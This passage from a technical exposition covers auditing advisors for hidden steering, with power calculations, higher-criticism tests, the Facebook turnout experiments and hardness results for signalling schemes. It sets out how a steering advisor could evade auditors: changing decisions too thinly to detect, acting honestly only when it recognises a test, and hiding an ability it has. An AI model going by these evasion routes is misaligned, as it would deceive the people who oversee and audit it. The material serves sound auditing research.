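Good advice often depends on who gets it. If half the drivers in the two-road example stayed at home, the benevolent navigation service would send a third of the remaining drivers, instead of a sixth, to the side road on slow days. The number of drivers affects everyone's delay, so the exclusion principle doesn't apply.

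An honest advisor may also respond to thresholds if its test gives more than a pass or a fail. Suppose the test gives three results:

- *Top:* 200 good products and 50 bad ones.
- *Middle:* 100 good products and 80 bad ones.
- *Bottom:* 570 bad products.

An honest advisor recommends the top and middle groups to customers with a threshold of 0.5, but only the top group to those with a threshold of 0.75. The share of bad products it recommends falls from 19 to 7 percent, even though the advisor isn't steering anyone.

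The auditor can still distinguish this advisor from a seller with the same test by checking how often the recommendations are right.

| Customer's threshold | Honest advisor's recommendations that are good | Steering seller's recommendations that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 75% |

The honest advisor recommends only products that are at least as likely to be good as the customer requires, so their average likelihood of being good is above the customer's threshold unless all of them are borderline. The seller adds worse products until the average falls exactly to the threshold. The honest advisor's average could match one threshold by luck, but it is unlikely to match a whole series of them.

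On social media, the auditor may not know what would serve each user. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes comparing a user's feed with a baseline, the content that the same user would see without filtering. On Twitter, this could be the chronological timeline. Because each user has their own baseline, the auditor doesn't have to treat every difference between users' feeds as suspicious.

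### Problems with the experiments

Test customers may not behave like real ones. If a test account claims a threshold of 0.75 but buys everything, a seller that learns from sales will learn that it can recommend every bad product to that account, instead of only 1/7 of them. If the account never buys anything, the seller has nothing to gain by persuading it. Neither account would show how the seller treats customers who are actually cautious.

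Changing one part of the market can also affect the rest. Before the auditor removed the commission on blue products, the seller recommended 43 percent of the bad products in each colour. Afterwards it recommended 86 percent of the bad red ones and none of the bad blue ones. The auditor can conclude that commissions influence the advice, but not that they cause the seller to recommend 86 percent of bad products, because the experiment itself moved bad recommendations from blue to red. The auditor could avoid this problem by removing all commissions in some towns and none in others, provided customers in different towns don't share their experiences.

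Some states are impossible or too harmful to fake. An auditor can submit a leaking kettle, but it can't make a bank insolvent to see what a regulator tells depositors. It could instead submit old cases under new names, if the advisor wouldn't recognize them, or change only the receivers. When the receivers' threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of all products that the steering seller recommends falls from 60 to 40 percent, and the auditor can observe this without knowing which products are bad. Under full disclosure the share would stay at 30 percent, and the share that passes the faulty test would stay at 60 percent.

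In all these experiments, the advisor must notice the new circumstances without realizing that it is being audited, because an advisor that recognizes a test can give honest advice until the test ends.

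## How much steering can be hidden by spreading it thinly

An advisor that can't recognize an audit can still avoid detection by steering very little. If it changes one decision in 200, an auditor who sees a few hundred decisions is very unlikely to notice, because chance alone causes much larger differences. How much the advisor can steer without being detected depends on how much data the auditor has and how the advisor spreads its influence among the receivers.

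### Power and sample size

The *power* of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the advisor is steering. The auditor also has to limit false alarms, for example by choosing a test that flags an honest advisor only 5 percent of the time.

Suppose receivers choose between two actions, and without steering each takes the first with probability $p_0$. The advisor raises this to $p_0 + \delta$. The auditor sees $n$ independent decisions, knows $p_0$ exactly and knows which action the advisor would favour. Without steering, the share of receivers who take the first action has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$.

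1. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, the auditor raises an alarm only if the share is more than 1.645 standard deviations above $p_0$.
2. To get a power of 80 percent, the expected share under steering has to be another 0.842 standard deviations above that cut-off.
3. The shift $\delta$ must therefore be at least 2.487 standard deviations, which gives

$$n = \frac{2.487^2\; p_0(1-p_0)}{\delta^2}.$$

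With $p_0 = 0.5$, detecting a shift of half a percentage point takes about 62,000 decisions. Detecting a five-point shift takes only about 620, because a shift ten times as large needs a hundredth of the data.

This calculation is very sensitive to the baseline. If the true baseline is 50.5 percent and the auditor believes it is 50, an honest advisor will fail the test 80 percent of the time. A randomized comparison avoids the problem, because the auditor can measure the baseline in a group that gets no advice. But both groups' shares now vary by chance, so the auditor needs about 124,000 decisions in each group.

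Some of the steering in earlier examples is easy to detect by this standard. The navigation service with a sponsor on the highway sends 14.0 percent of drivers to the side road on slow days, compared with 16.7 percent under the best scheme for drivers. An auditor who sampled about 1,150 drivers on slow days would detect this difference 80 percent of the time, but would not learn the reason for it.

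### The square-root rule

The same formula shows how many decisions an advisor can change before the auditor has an 80 percent chance of noticing. At a baseline of 0.5, the number is

$$n\delta = 2.487 \times 0.5\sqrt{n} \approx 1.24\sqrt{n}.$$

That is about 124 decisions out of 10,000, or 1,240 out of a million. As the record grows, the advisor can safely change more decisions, but a smaller share of the total.

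The advisor may need to change only a small share of decisions. Suppose a million people vote independently, each as if tossing a fair coin. The number of votes for a candidate then has a standard deviation of 500. If the advisor switches 500 votes to its candidate, the candidate's chance of winning rises from 50 to 84 percent.

| Votes switched | Candidate's chance of winning | Power with one vote on record | Power with ten such votes on record |
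|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 250 | 69% | 13% | 47% |
| 500 | 84% | 26% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 64% | over 99% |

If the advisor switched a number of votes proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, the chance of winning and the power in each row would be the same for an electorate of any size. A larger electorate therefore gives the auditor no advantage, because close results become possible with a smaller percentage of switched votes.

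Repetition helps the auditor. An advisor that switches 500 votes in every round of voting has switched 5,000 after ten rounds, while the chance variation in the total has grown only to about 1,580. But an advisor that has an objective for only one of the ten rounds can steer that round alone, and a test that pools all ten then has only 9 percent power to detect the steering.

Real elections can be closer than this. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, less than 0.01 percent of those cast (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). Switching 269 votes would have reversed the result. Even if Floridians had voted independently with even odds and the auditor had known it, a test would have had at most an 8 percent chance of detecting a shift that small, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

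### Pushing receivers in different directions

So far, the advisor has pushed everyone the same way. Suppose instead that it encourages some receivers to buy and discourages others, and the auditor doesn't know which are which. Total sales could then stay the same.

The auditor can still check whether individual receivers stray too far from the baseline in either direction. If receiver $i$ buys in a share $x_i$ of cases, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that share without steering, the auditor calculates

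$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{x_i - p_0}{s}\right)^2.$$

Without steering, $Q$ averages $N$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2N}$. If the advisor shifts every receiver by $\delta$ in one direction or the other, $Q$ rises by about $N(\delta/s)^2$. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) explains that no test does better than $Q$ in the worst case when the auditor knows only a lower bound on the sum of the squared shifts.

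With 10,000 receivers who each make 100 decisions, $s$ is 5 percentage points. To detect steering with 80 percent power, an auditor using the sum of squares needs a shift of about 0.94 points per receiver. An auditor who knew each receiver's direction would need only 0.12 points. The advisor can therefore change about 9,400 of the million decisions before the first auditor is likely to notice, compared with 1,240 for the second.

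An auditor with a theory of the hidden objective can recover most of the lost power. For example, if the auditor suspects that the advisor encourages buyers in rich towns and discourages them in poor ones, it can give each receiver's shift the sign the theory implies and add up the results. It can test 1,000 such theories, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.005 percent, and detect a shift of 0.24 points if one of them is right. It can't list every theory, since there are $2^{10,000}$ ways to divide 10,000 receivers into two groups, and finding the right one may be computationally infeasible.

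The auditor also has to see each receiver decide more than once. If each receiver makes only one decision, an advisor could dictate every decision by coin toss, and the record would look exactly like free choices by people with a baseline of 0.5. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, prove that with one yes-or-no observation per unit and effects of unknown direction, every test is powerless, however strong the effects are.

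### Steering a few receivers

An advisor could also concentrate its steering on a few receivers. Suppose it changes 500 of the million decisions, all made by 40 of the 10,000 receivers. Each of the 40 now buys 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50. The auditor knows that steering would raise sales, but not which receivers to look at.

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Total number of purchases | 26% |
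| Sum of squares | 54% |
| Highest number of purchases by any one receiver | 52% |
| Number of receivers with at least 65 purchases | 87% |

Without steering, about 18 of the 10,000 receivers would buy at least 65 times out of 100. About 14 of the 40 steered receivers also do so, which brings the expected number to 31. None of these receivers is suspicious alone, but the auditor raises an alarm when there are at least 26 of them.

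The auditor had to choose a cut-off, in this case 65, and the best choice depends on how many receivers the advisor steers and how strongly. A method called *higher criticism* avoids this choice. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the name to the statistician John Tukey. He told a story about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of his 250 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, although chance alone would have produced 12.5 on average.

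Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level and take the largest value. For each receiver, the auditor works out the *p-value*, the probability that someone the advisor wasn't steering would buy at least as often. It sorts these from smallest to largest, as $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(N)}$, and computes

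$$HC = \max_{1 \le i \le N/2} \sqrt{N}\,\frac{i/N - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1 - p_{(i)})}}.$$

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) recommends leaving out p-values below $1/N$ because they make the score erratic. In its simulations of 5,000 to 125,000 tests, the score then exceeds about 3.2 or 3.3 by chance 5 percent of the time. With the 40 steered receivers, the score at a cut-off of 67 purchases averages 3.9, so the auditor will usually raise an alarm without having chosen a cut-off in advance.

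The statistician Yuri Ingster worked out when a test can succeed in such cases. Suppose the advisor steers a share $N^{-\beta}$ of the receivers, with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, and shifts each by $\sqrt{2r\log N}$ standard deviations. The argument below is Donoho and Jin's and leaves out logarithmic factors.

1. Count the receivers whose records are more than $\sqrt{2q\log N}$ standard deviations above the baseline. By chance there are about $N^{1-q}$ of them, give or take $N^{(1-q)/2}$.
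2. The steered receivers add about $N^{1-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$, for $q$ above $r$.
3. The auditor succeeds in a large population if the added number outgrows the chance variation, which requires

$$\frac{1+q}{2} - \beta - (\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2 > 0.$$

4. The best choice is $q = 4r$ if $r$ is below 1/4, and $q = 1$ otherwise. Substituting these values shows that $r$ must exceed

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\ (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

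This is the *detection boundary*. As the population grows, every test fails below the boundary, but higher criticism succeeds above it, even though the auditor doesn't know $\beta$ or $r$. When the shift is small, the best cut-off is twice the shift because, although few steered receivers get that far, even fewer receivers do so by chance.

For 10,000 receivers with 100 decisions each, the detection boundary is a shift of about 6.8 points if the advisor steers 40 receivers, 10.7 points if it steers 10, and 21.5 points if it steers one. These figures come from a result about very large populations, and reliable detection among 10,000 receivers requires a larger shift.

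According to Arias-Castro and colleagues, the simpler tests are close to optimal in some cases: the sum of squares when the advisor steers at least about $\sqrt N$ receivers (here 100), and the highest single record when it steers at most about $N^{1/4}$ (here 10). Forty receivers is between these two limits. The sum of squares is especially poor at detecting a single victim. If one receiver bought all 100 times, the sum of squares would raise an alarm only 17 percent of the time, although anyone who looked at the highest record would notice.

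These results assume that records follow a normal distribution, which is a fair approximation for 100 decisions. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends both the boundary and the success of higher criticism to many other distributions. But the method fails when receivers make very few decisions. With only five decisions each, about 625 of the 10,000 receivers would make the same choice every time by chance, give or take 24. An advisor that completely controlled 20 receivers would add only 19 to that number.

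Real receivers also differ in their tastes, so some will buy 65 times out of 100 without any encouragement. An auditor who assumes they all have a baseline of 50 percent will raise false alarms. The assumed baseline can make a large difference. In a set of leukaemia data, Donoho and Jin found a higher-criticism score of 6.1, which has a probability of about 1 in 20,000 if measurements without any real effect are normally distributed. When they randomly shuffled the actual data to estimate that probability, it was about 1 in 100.

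Concentrating its influence made the advisor easier to detect, with a test power of up to 87 percent. If it had spread the same 500 changed decisions evenly over all 10,000 receivers, each receiver's probability of buying would have risen by only 0.05, and no test could have had a power above 26 percent.

### Shocks that everyone shares

All these calculations assume that receivers decide independently, apart from the advisor's influence. But a news story or a price change can affect many people's decisions at once, and people also influence each other. *Yahtzee*, which matches Facebook users to public voting records, notes that turnout is strongly correlated among friends, relatives and coworkers. *Social networks and voter turnout* cites a field experiment by Nickerson in two-voter households. Someone spoke to one voter about voting, and 60 percent of the effect passed on to the other.

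If every pair of decisions has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ of them are only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 decisions are worth about 99. The smallest shift the auditor can detect 80 percent of the time rises from 1.2 to 12.5 points. More receivers hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 100 here.

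Shared shocks also make steering less effective. In the election with a million voters, a correlation of 0.01 between votes raises the standard deviation of the vote count from 500 to about 50,000. An advisor that switches 500 votes would raise its candidate's chance of winning only from 50 to 50.4 percent. Its steering would be much more effective if it waited until most of the shocks had happened and polls showed a close race. An auditor could use the same polls to improve its baseline, but polls are rarely accurate enough to reveal a shift of 500 votes.

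Randomizing within the population solves much of this problem. If the auditor can give half of the 10,000 receivers neutral advice, a news story affects both halves equally and drops out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. With $m$ receivers in each half, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2\,p_0(1-p_0)(1-\rho)}{m},$$

so the correlation now slightly reduces the noise. The smallest shift the auditor can reliably detect falls from 12.5 to about 2.5 points.

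This works only if the advice to one half doesn't reach the other. If neighbours talk, the auditor may have to randomize whole towns, and then any shock to a town no longer cancels out. With 100 receivers per town and a correlation of 0.05 between people in the same town, the auditor needs about six times as many receivers as it would if they were independent.

Correlation also affects higher criticism, because one shock can produce a cluster of extreme records. Donoho and Jin report that the standard version can perform badly under strong correlation. Hall and Jin developed a version that first transforms the data using the correlations, which the auditor must know or be able to estimate accurately. It works when the correlation between records fades quickly enough as the distance between them grows.

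### The Facebook turnout experiment

Bond and colleagues measured a thin effect of this kind during the 2010 US congressional elections. Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with a button to report that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

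Users who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw nothing, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The message without pictures had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message with pictures directly got about 60,000 people to vote, and another 280,000 indirectly through their close friends.

This experiment shows that a platform can change hundreds of thousands of decisions with an effect that most studies would miss, although it did not test hidden steering, because the message didn't favour any party. Bond and colleagues suggest that earlier research may have found online appeals ineffective because its samples were too small.

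The experiment itself had only slightly more statistical power than it needed. If the true effect was 0.39 points, a one-sided test with that standard error would detect it about 74 percent of the time. The small control group limited the power. It contained only about 63,000 matched users, assuming the same share of users could be matched in every group. Splitting the matched users evenly between the picture message and no message would have made the estimate about five times as precise.

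The comparison also leaves out most of the estimated effect, because nearly all users saw the message and people in the control group had friends who had seen it and could have influenced them. An auditor who only compared the two groups would find only the 60,000 direct votes, missing the 280,000 indirect ones. Bond and colleagues had to compare the friends of users in different groups to estimate the indirect votes.

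Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and matched 15 million users to voting records. They assigned Facebook users to see a banner, feed stories about friends who had voted, both or neither. Turnout was 74.08 percent among those assigned to both and 73.91 percent among those assigned to neither. The 0.17-point difference could be due to chance, because only about 150,000 matched users were assigned to neither.

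After Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They put the total at about 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them indirect. The adjustment narrowed the interval only slightly, and the result became significant mainly because the estimate was higher. When effects are this small, an auditor should decide which adjustments to make before seeing the results. Otherwise it could try several and report whichever suggests steering.

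### Learning the scheme from experience

A receiver who doesn't know the signalling scheme also has to learn it from a limited record, which restricts what the advisor can do. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers who learn the true state after each round, count how often each state followed each signal, and act on those frequencies.

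The sales-maximizing scheme in the product example works badly with such receivers. Half of the recommended products are good, which is exactly the customers' threshold for buying. In any finite record, the share of good products is about as likely to be slightly below half as slightly above it, so customers refuse to buy about half the time, however long they have been learning.

The seller can fix this by leaving a margin. If it recommends 35 percent of the bad products instead of 43 percent, then 55 percent of its recommendations are good. After a customer has seen about 270 recommendations, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least half of them were good. The seller recommends 54.5 percent of products instead of 60 percent, but it sells nearly all of those it recommends.

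Probine and colleagues prove a general bound on how much the advisor loses because receivers are still learning. With $S$ signals and $k$ rounds, the loss is at most about $\sqrt{S/k}$ if signals are equally common and, for each signal, the randomness of the state is in fixed proportion to the posterior's distance from the nearest point where receivers would change their action. The bound grows as the posteriors get closer to such points, and it gives no guarantee when a posterior is exactly at one.

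Some schemes take a long time to learn. Probine and colleagues construct a series of problems with $n$ states in which a near-optimal scheme needs about $n$ equally common signals, each with a posterior close to a point where receivers would change their action. With such a scheme, the advisor needs at least on the order of $n^4$ rounds to come within $1/n$ of its best payoff. In comparable games where the advisor's opponent only has to learn how often the advisor takes each action, on the order of $n^3 \log n$ rounds are enough.

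They also design schemes that are easier to learn. In one example, a city planner warns visitors about 20 possible incidents, and the visitors have 100 rounds to learn what the warnings mean. Most of the planner's payoff comes from two signals, compared with four under the scheme that is best for visitors who already know it. The visitors' best action after each signal is also better than the alternatives by a wider margin.

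An auditor estimating the scheme needs about 9,600 recommendations to measure, within one percentage point and with 95 percent confidence, the share of recommended products that are good. If the advisor instead uses ten equally common signals, the auditor needs about 9,600 cases of each signal.

The advisor's motive is also harder to identify when receivers are learning. If a seller leaves a margin for customers who are still learning, it no longer brings them exactly to their threshold, so its record fails the exact test for an advisor that wants only sales. To allow for this, the auditor would have to estimate how much experience customers had and work out which scheme would sell the most to them.

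## When the best signalling scheme is too hard to compute

To judge whether an advisor has departed from its declared objective, an auditor has to know the best advice for that objective. Finding it takes a few lines of arithmetic in the product example, but can take more computing power than anyone has when there are many states or when receivers affect one another.

### Cases the auditor can solve

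With one receiver and a short list of states, Dughmi and Xu write the advisor's problem as a linear program with one variable for each state-action pair. The product example needs only four variables.

The list of states gets long when the state has many parts. In one of Dughmi and Xu's examples, an investor chooses between two stocks, and each stock is equally likely to be any of three types.

| Type of stock | Short-term return | Long-term return |
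|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | Slightly more than 1 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 0 |

The investor cares only about short-term returns and the adviser only about long-term ones. Full disclosure and silence both give an average long-term return of 1/3. The adviser's best scheme is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. The investor is willing to follow this advice, which raises the average to 5/9. If an adviser declares that it pursues long-term returns but achieves only 1/3, the auditor knows the adviser could have done much better.

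With 20 stocks there are about 3.5 billion states, and the linear program has 70 billion variables. Dughmi and Xu find a shortcut for stocks whose types are independent and have the same probabilities. At least one of the best schemes then treats all the stocks alike, so the auditor only has to find two short lists of probabilities, one for the type of the recommended stock and one for the type of any other stock. The computing time is *polynomial*, which means it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

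If the stocks are independent but not alike, finding the adviser's best average payoff exactly is *#P-hard*, at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether an adviser could follow the best scheme, one recommendation at a time, without calculating that average. If so, an adviser could be giving the best possible advice while the auditor had no benchmark to compare it with.

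An approximate benchmark is easier to compute. Dughmi and Xu draw a random sample of states and solve the linear program for that sample. The resulting scheme comes within $\epsilon$ of the best payoff, provided the investor accepts recommendations up to $\epsilon$ worse than the best alternative. The method runs in polynomial time but can still be impractical. For 10 stocks, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, their guarantee requires about 1.5 billion sampled states, although fewer might be enough.

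### Finding a planted clique

In the harder cases, the receivers play a game against each other, and much of the evidence that these cases are hard comes from a problem about graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and a *clique* is a group of nodes in which every pair is linked.

The *planted clique problem* starts with a graph of a million nodes, where a coin toss for each pair decides whether the two are linked. All missing links among 300 randomly chosen nodes are then added. The task is to find those 300 nodes from the finished graph.

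A random graph of this size rarely contains a clique of more than 33 nodes, so an auditor could in principle settle the question by checking every group of 34 nodes, but there are more than $10^{165}$ such groups. Counting links doesn't easily reveal the clique either, because an ordinary node has about 500,000 links, give or take 500, and belonging to the clique adds only about 150.

The best known polynomial-time algorithms find a planted clique only if its size is at least on the order of $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes in the graph. The *planted clique conjecture* is that no polynomial-time algorithm reliably finds cliques of some smaller size that still grows faster than a power of $\log n$. Dughmi (2018), in *On the Hardness of Signaling*, cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The conjecture also concerns what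 happens as $n$ grows, so it doesn't guarantee that the problem is hard for a graph of a fixed size, such as a million nodes.

### From cliques to signals

Dughmi turns this puzzle into an advisor's problem. An attacker and a defender compete over a network, in which one randomly drawn node $\theta$ is vulnerable. That node is the state. The attacker picks a node $a$ and gains 1 if it has a link to $\theta$. The defender guards a set $D$ of up to $d$ nodes, and the attacker pays a fine $\rho$ for each of the nodes $\theta$ and $a$ that the defender guards. The attacker's payoff is

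$$\mathbf{1}[\theta \text{ and } a \text{ have a link}] - \rho\,|D \cap \{\theta, a\}|,$$

and the defender's is the opposite. The advisor knows $\theta$, makes one public announcement and wants the attacker to do well.

Suppose the graph has a million nodes and cliques of 300, the defender can guard one node, and the fine is 2.

- *The advisor says nothing.* The attacker finds a link about half the time and averages 0.5.
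- *The advisor names the vulnerable node.* The attacker picks a neighbour, but the defender guards the vulnerable node, so the attacker gets −1.
- *The advisor names a clique that contains the vulnerable node.* The attacker picks a random member and almost always finds a link. The defender can guard only one of the 300 nodes, so the attacker averages about 0.98.

One clique would help only when the vulnerable node was in it. Dughmi therefore plants $3n/k$ cliques of size $k$ (10,000 cliques here), which together cover about 95 percent of the nodes. He proves that in large graphs of this kind, announcing the clique almost certainly earns the attacker an average of at least 0.8. He also proves that a fast algorithm can recover a fixed share of the cliques from any scheme whose value exceeds 0.5 by a fixed margin.

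Planting so many cliques might seem to make them easier to find, but Dughmi shows that it doesn't:

1. Take a graph with one planted clique that nobody can find.
2. Plant the other cliques yourself, at random.
3. Run any algorithm that recovers a fixed share of all the cliques.
4. The original clique looks just like the added ones, so the algorithm has a fixed chance of recovering it too.

A fast way to compute near-optimal announcements would therefore find planted cliques and refute the conjecture.

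Detecting that the cliques exist is much easier than finding them. In the example, they add about 224 million links, while chance changes the total by only about 350,000. An auditor could count the links and conclude that a scheme worth 0.8 probably exists, yet be unable to find it.

### How close an approximation is out of reach

In this version of the game, the fine has to grow with the cliques, so Dughmi's result rules out computing the exact optimum but not approximating it to within a fixed fraction of the range of payoffs. He rules out that approximation only for a version in which the defender guards many nodes at once and so has an enormous number of options.

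Bhaskar and colleagues remove that restriction. They replace the defender with an opponent who has many extra moves, each of which penalizes an announcement or an attack that concentrates on too few nodes. Payoffs in their game run from about −20 to 20, and some scheme is worth at least 0.99, but a fast algorithm for finding one worth 0.97 could also be used to find planted cliques.

They also prove, without relying on cliques, that it is *NP-hard* to approximate the best scheme to any desired precision in time polynomial in that precision. A fast method for this would give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP).

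Rubinstein relies instead on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which holds that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. He turns a puzzle with $n$ variables into a game of size $N$, where $N$ is roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$. Each player fills in about $\sqrt n$ of the variables, just enough to give the two players' answers a good chance of constraining each other, as in the birthday paradox. If the puzzle takes about $2^n$ steps, the game takes about $N^{\log N}$.

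| Setting | What no fast method can guarantee | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One receiver, independent actions that differ | The exact best payoff | #P-hard problems have no fast solution | Dughmi and Xu |
| Two opposed players | The exact best scheme | Planted clique | Dughmi |
| Two opposed players | Any desired precision | P ≠ NP | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Two opposed players | A certain fixed error | Planted clique | Bhaskar and colleagues |
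| Two opposed players | A certain fixed error | Exponential time hypothesis | Rubinstein |
| Two opposed players | A certain fixed percentage of the best payoff | P ≠ NP | Rubinstein |
| Two opposed players, advisor departs from its published scheme | Almost anything | P ≠ NP | Rubinstein |
| Drivers, public announcements | An average delay less than 4/3 of the best | P ≠ NP | Bhaskar and colleagues |

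An algorithm by Cheng and colleagues solves the fixed-error problem in *quasi-polynomial* time, about $n^{\log n}$ with a larger exponent for smaller errors. Ignoring constants, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about 4 billion steps when $n$ is 50, which is easy for a computer, but about $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 1,000, which is impractical. Rubinstein's result implies that no algorithm can be substantially faster if the exponential time hypothesis is true.

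When delays rise linearly with traffic, full disclosure already guarantees drivers the 4/3 in the last row. So unless P = NP, no efficiently computable scheme can guarantee more than a navigation service that tells every driver everything it knows, although on a particular network it may be easy to do better.

### Checking a claim that no better scheme exists

The auditor could leave the computing to the advisor and just check the answer, though this works only in part. In these two-player games, the auditor can quickly calculate the value of any given scheme, so an advisor can prove that a scheme worth 0.8 exists by showing it to the auditor.

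Proving that no other scheme does better is harder. The proof would assign a number to each state so that no posterior is worth more to the advisor than the average of those numbers, weighted by the posterior's probabilities. With one receiver, the auditor can check the numbers by solving a small linear program for each action, but Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with two opposed players, checking them precisely is NP-hard, even if every state has the same number. The auditor might therefore have no feasible way to verify a correct proof that the advisor's scheme is the best.

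The auditor's other tests can also require a lot of computation. Mensch's second axiom uses the corners of the region of beliefs at which each action is best. Suppose exactly one of 20 products is faulty, and a customer returns a product only if the chance that it is the faulty one exceeds 10 percent. The region in which the customer keeps everything has 184,756 corners, one for each way of choosing 10 products and giving each a 10 percent chance of being faulty. With 40 products and a 5 percent threshold, it has about 138 billion. The auditor can avoid listing them, because a small linear program will find a corner that violates a proposed set of prices if one exists.

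Such a shortcut seems unlikely for games in general. Galambos (2019) shows in *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory* that checking whether players' observed choices fit Nash equilibrium under some preferences is NP-complete, so no fast solution is known.

### Inability or a hidden objective

Suppose an advisor says it wants to help the attacker but then tells it nothing, and the attacker averages 0.5. We cannot tell from the record whether the advisor was unable to find the cliques or found them and kept quiet because the defender was paying it.

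An advisor can't blame a lack of computing power if the attacker would have done better under a scheme that anyone could run, such as full disclosure or silence. For investors choosing among independent and statistically alike stocks, Dughmi and Xu give a simple scheme that labels each stock "high" or "low" separately. If none of the advisor's payoffs is negative, this scheme earns it at least 63 percent of the best possible payoff, so an advisor that earns less can't use that excuse either.

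The auditor can also set problems to which it knows the answer. It is easy to build a network with planted cliques, so the auditor can do this, record the cliques and submit the network as a test case. If the advisor finds the cliques when it works for the attacker but misses them when it works for the defender, it has the ability and is choosing when to use it. If it never finds them, it may lack the ability or be hiding it.

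An advisor with better algorithms than the auditor can steer more without being detected. Suppose the advisor can find all the cliques but, to help the defender, names one only a third of the time and otherwise says nothing. If its full scheme would give the attacker an average of 0.8, the attacker now averages 0.6. An auditor whose own best scheme gives the attacker 0.5 would think the advice excellent, because it couldn't tell that 0.8 was attainable.

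In this game, though, by Dughmi's second result, an auditor who knows a scheme worth 0.6 can quickly recover some of the cliques from it and start to see what a better scheme would look like. An advisor can avoid revealing this information only by keeping the value of its scheme close to 0.5.

The advisor faces the same difficulty. To use a scheme that others cannot feasibly compute, it needs far more computing power than they have or special knowledge of the problem, such as where the cliques are because it planted them.

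These theorems do not show that steering is undetectable, because they are about the difficulty of finding the best scheme, which many tests for steering don't require. An auditor who randomly assigns commissions and sees recommendations follow them has strong evidence of steering without knowing what the best advice was. Whether a steering scheme can look just like an honest one to every feasible test is a separate question. The NP-hardness results and Rubinstein's also concern the worst case, with games built to be difficult, so a real advisor's problem may be much easier. The planted clique results describe typical random graphs but rest on a conjecture.

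### A forecast test that is hard to cheat

Problems that are hard to compute can also help the auditor. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the calibration test, and the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that such a forecaster can pass any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and reliably passes truthful forecasters. But his theorem sets no limit on how much computation the forecaster needs to do this.

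Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a test that takes little time to run but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a hard problem. One version uses prime factors. The forecaster predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and the auditor reads the sequence as a number followed by a possible list of its factors. The forecaster fails only if both of these hold:

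1. The list is the correct factorization.
2. Given the number, the forecaster's predictions gave that list a probability below a small cut-off $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the number is 8,051 and the digits that follow give its factors, 97 and 83, in binary. A forecaster who does not know the factors and assigns 50 percent to each of the 14 binary digits gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 16,384, and fails if the cut-off is 1 percent.

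A truthful forecaster who knows the probabilities almost always passes. Each number has only one correct factorization, so this forecaster fails only when an answer with a true probability below $\varepsilon$ comes up. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then find the factors in about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts by drawing random answers from the forecaster's predictions. Many encryption systems depend on nobody being able to factor large numbers quickly.

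Fortnow and Vohra also give a test that a forecaster could pass without knowing the process behind the data only if it could solve *PSPACE-hard* problems. Such problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

Whether computational hardness protects an auditor from being cheated depends on the test and on the events being forecast. According to *Expressible inspections* (2013), researchers have found a polynomial-time way to cheat each calibration test, so Fortnow and Vohra's results don't help an auditor who checks only calibration. Their proofs also require that natural events can follow complicated patterns, such as encoding the factors of large numbers, which rain doesn't normally do.

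The factoring test detects missing information, whatever the reason it is missing. A forecaster who knew the factors but still forecast 50 percent would fail, as would one who knew nothing. A steering advisor could pass by forecasting these digits honestly and steering only on other events.

### Limits on computing and a shopper's receipts

An auditor might hope to narrow the identified set by ruling out objectives that are too hard for any real advisor to maximize. A result about shoppers suggests that this may achieve little. Choosing the best basket within a budget can be very hard for some utility functions, so economists might expect a shopper with limited computing power to leave different receipts from one with unlimited power.

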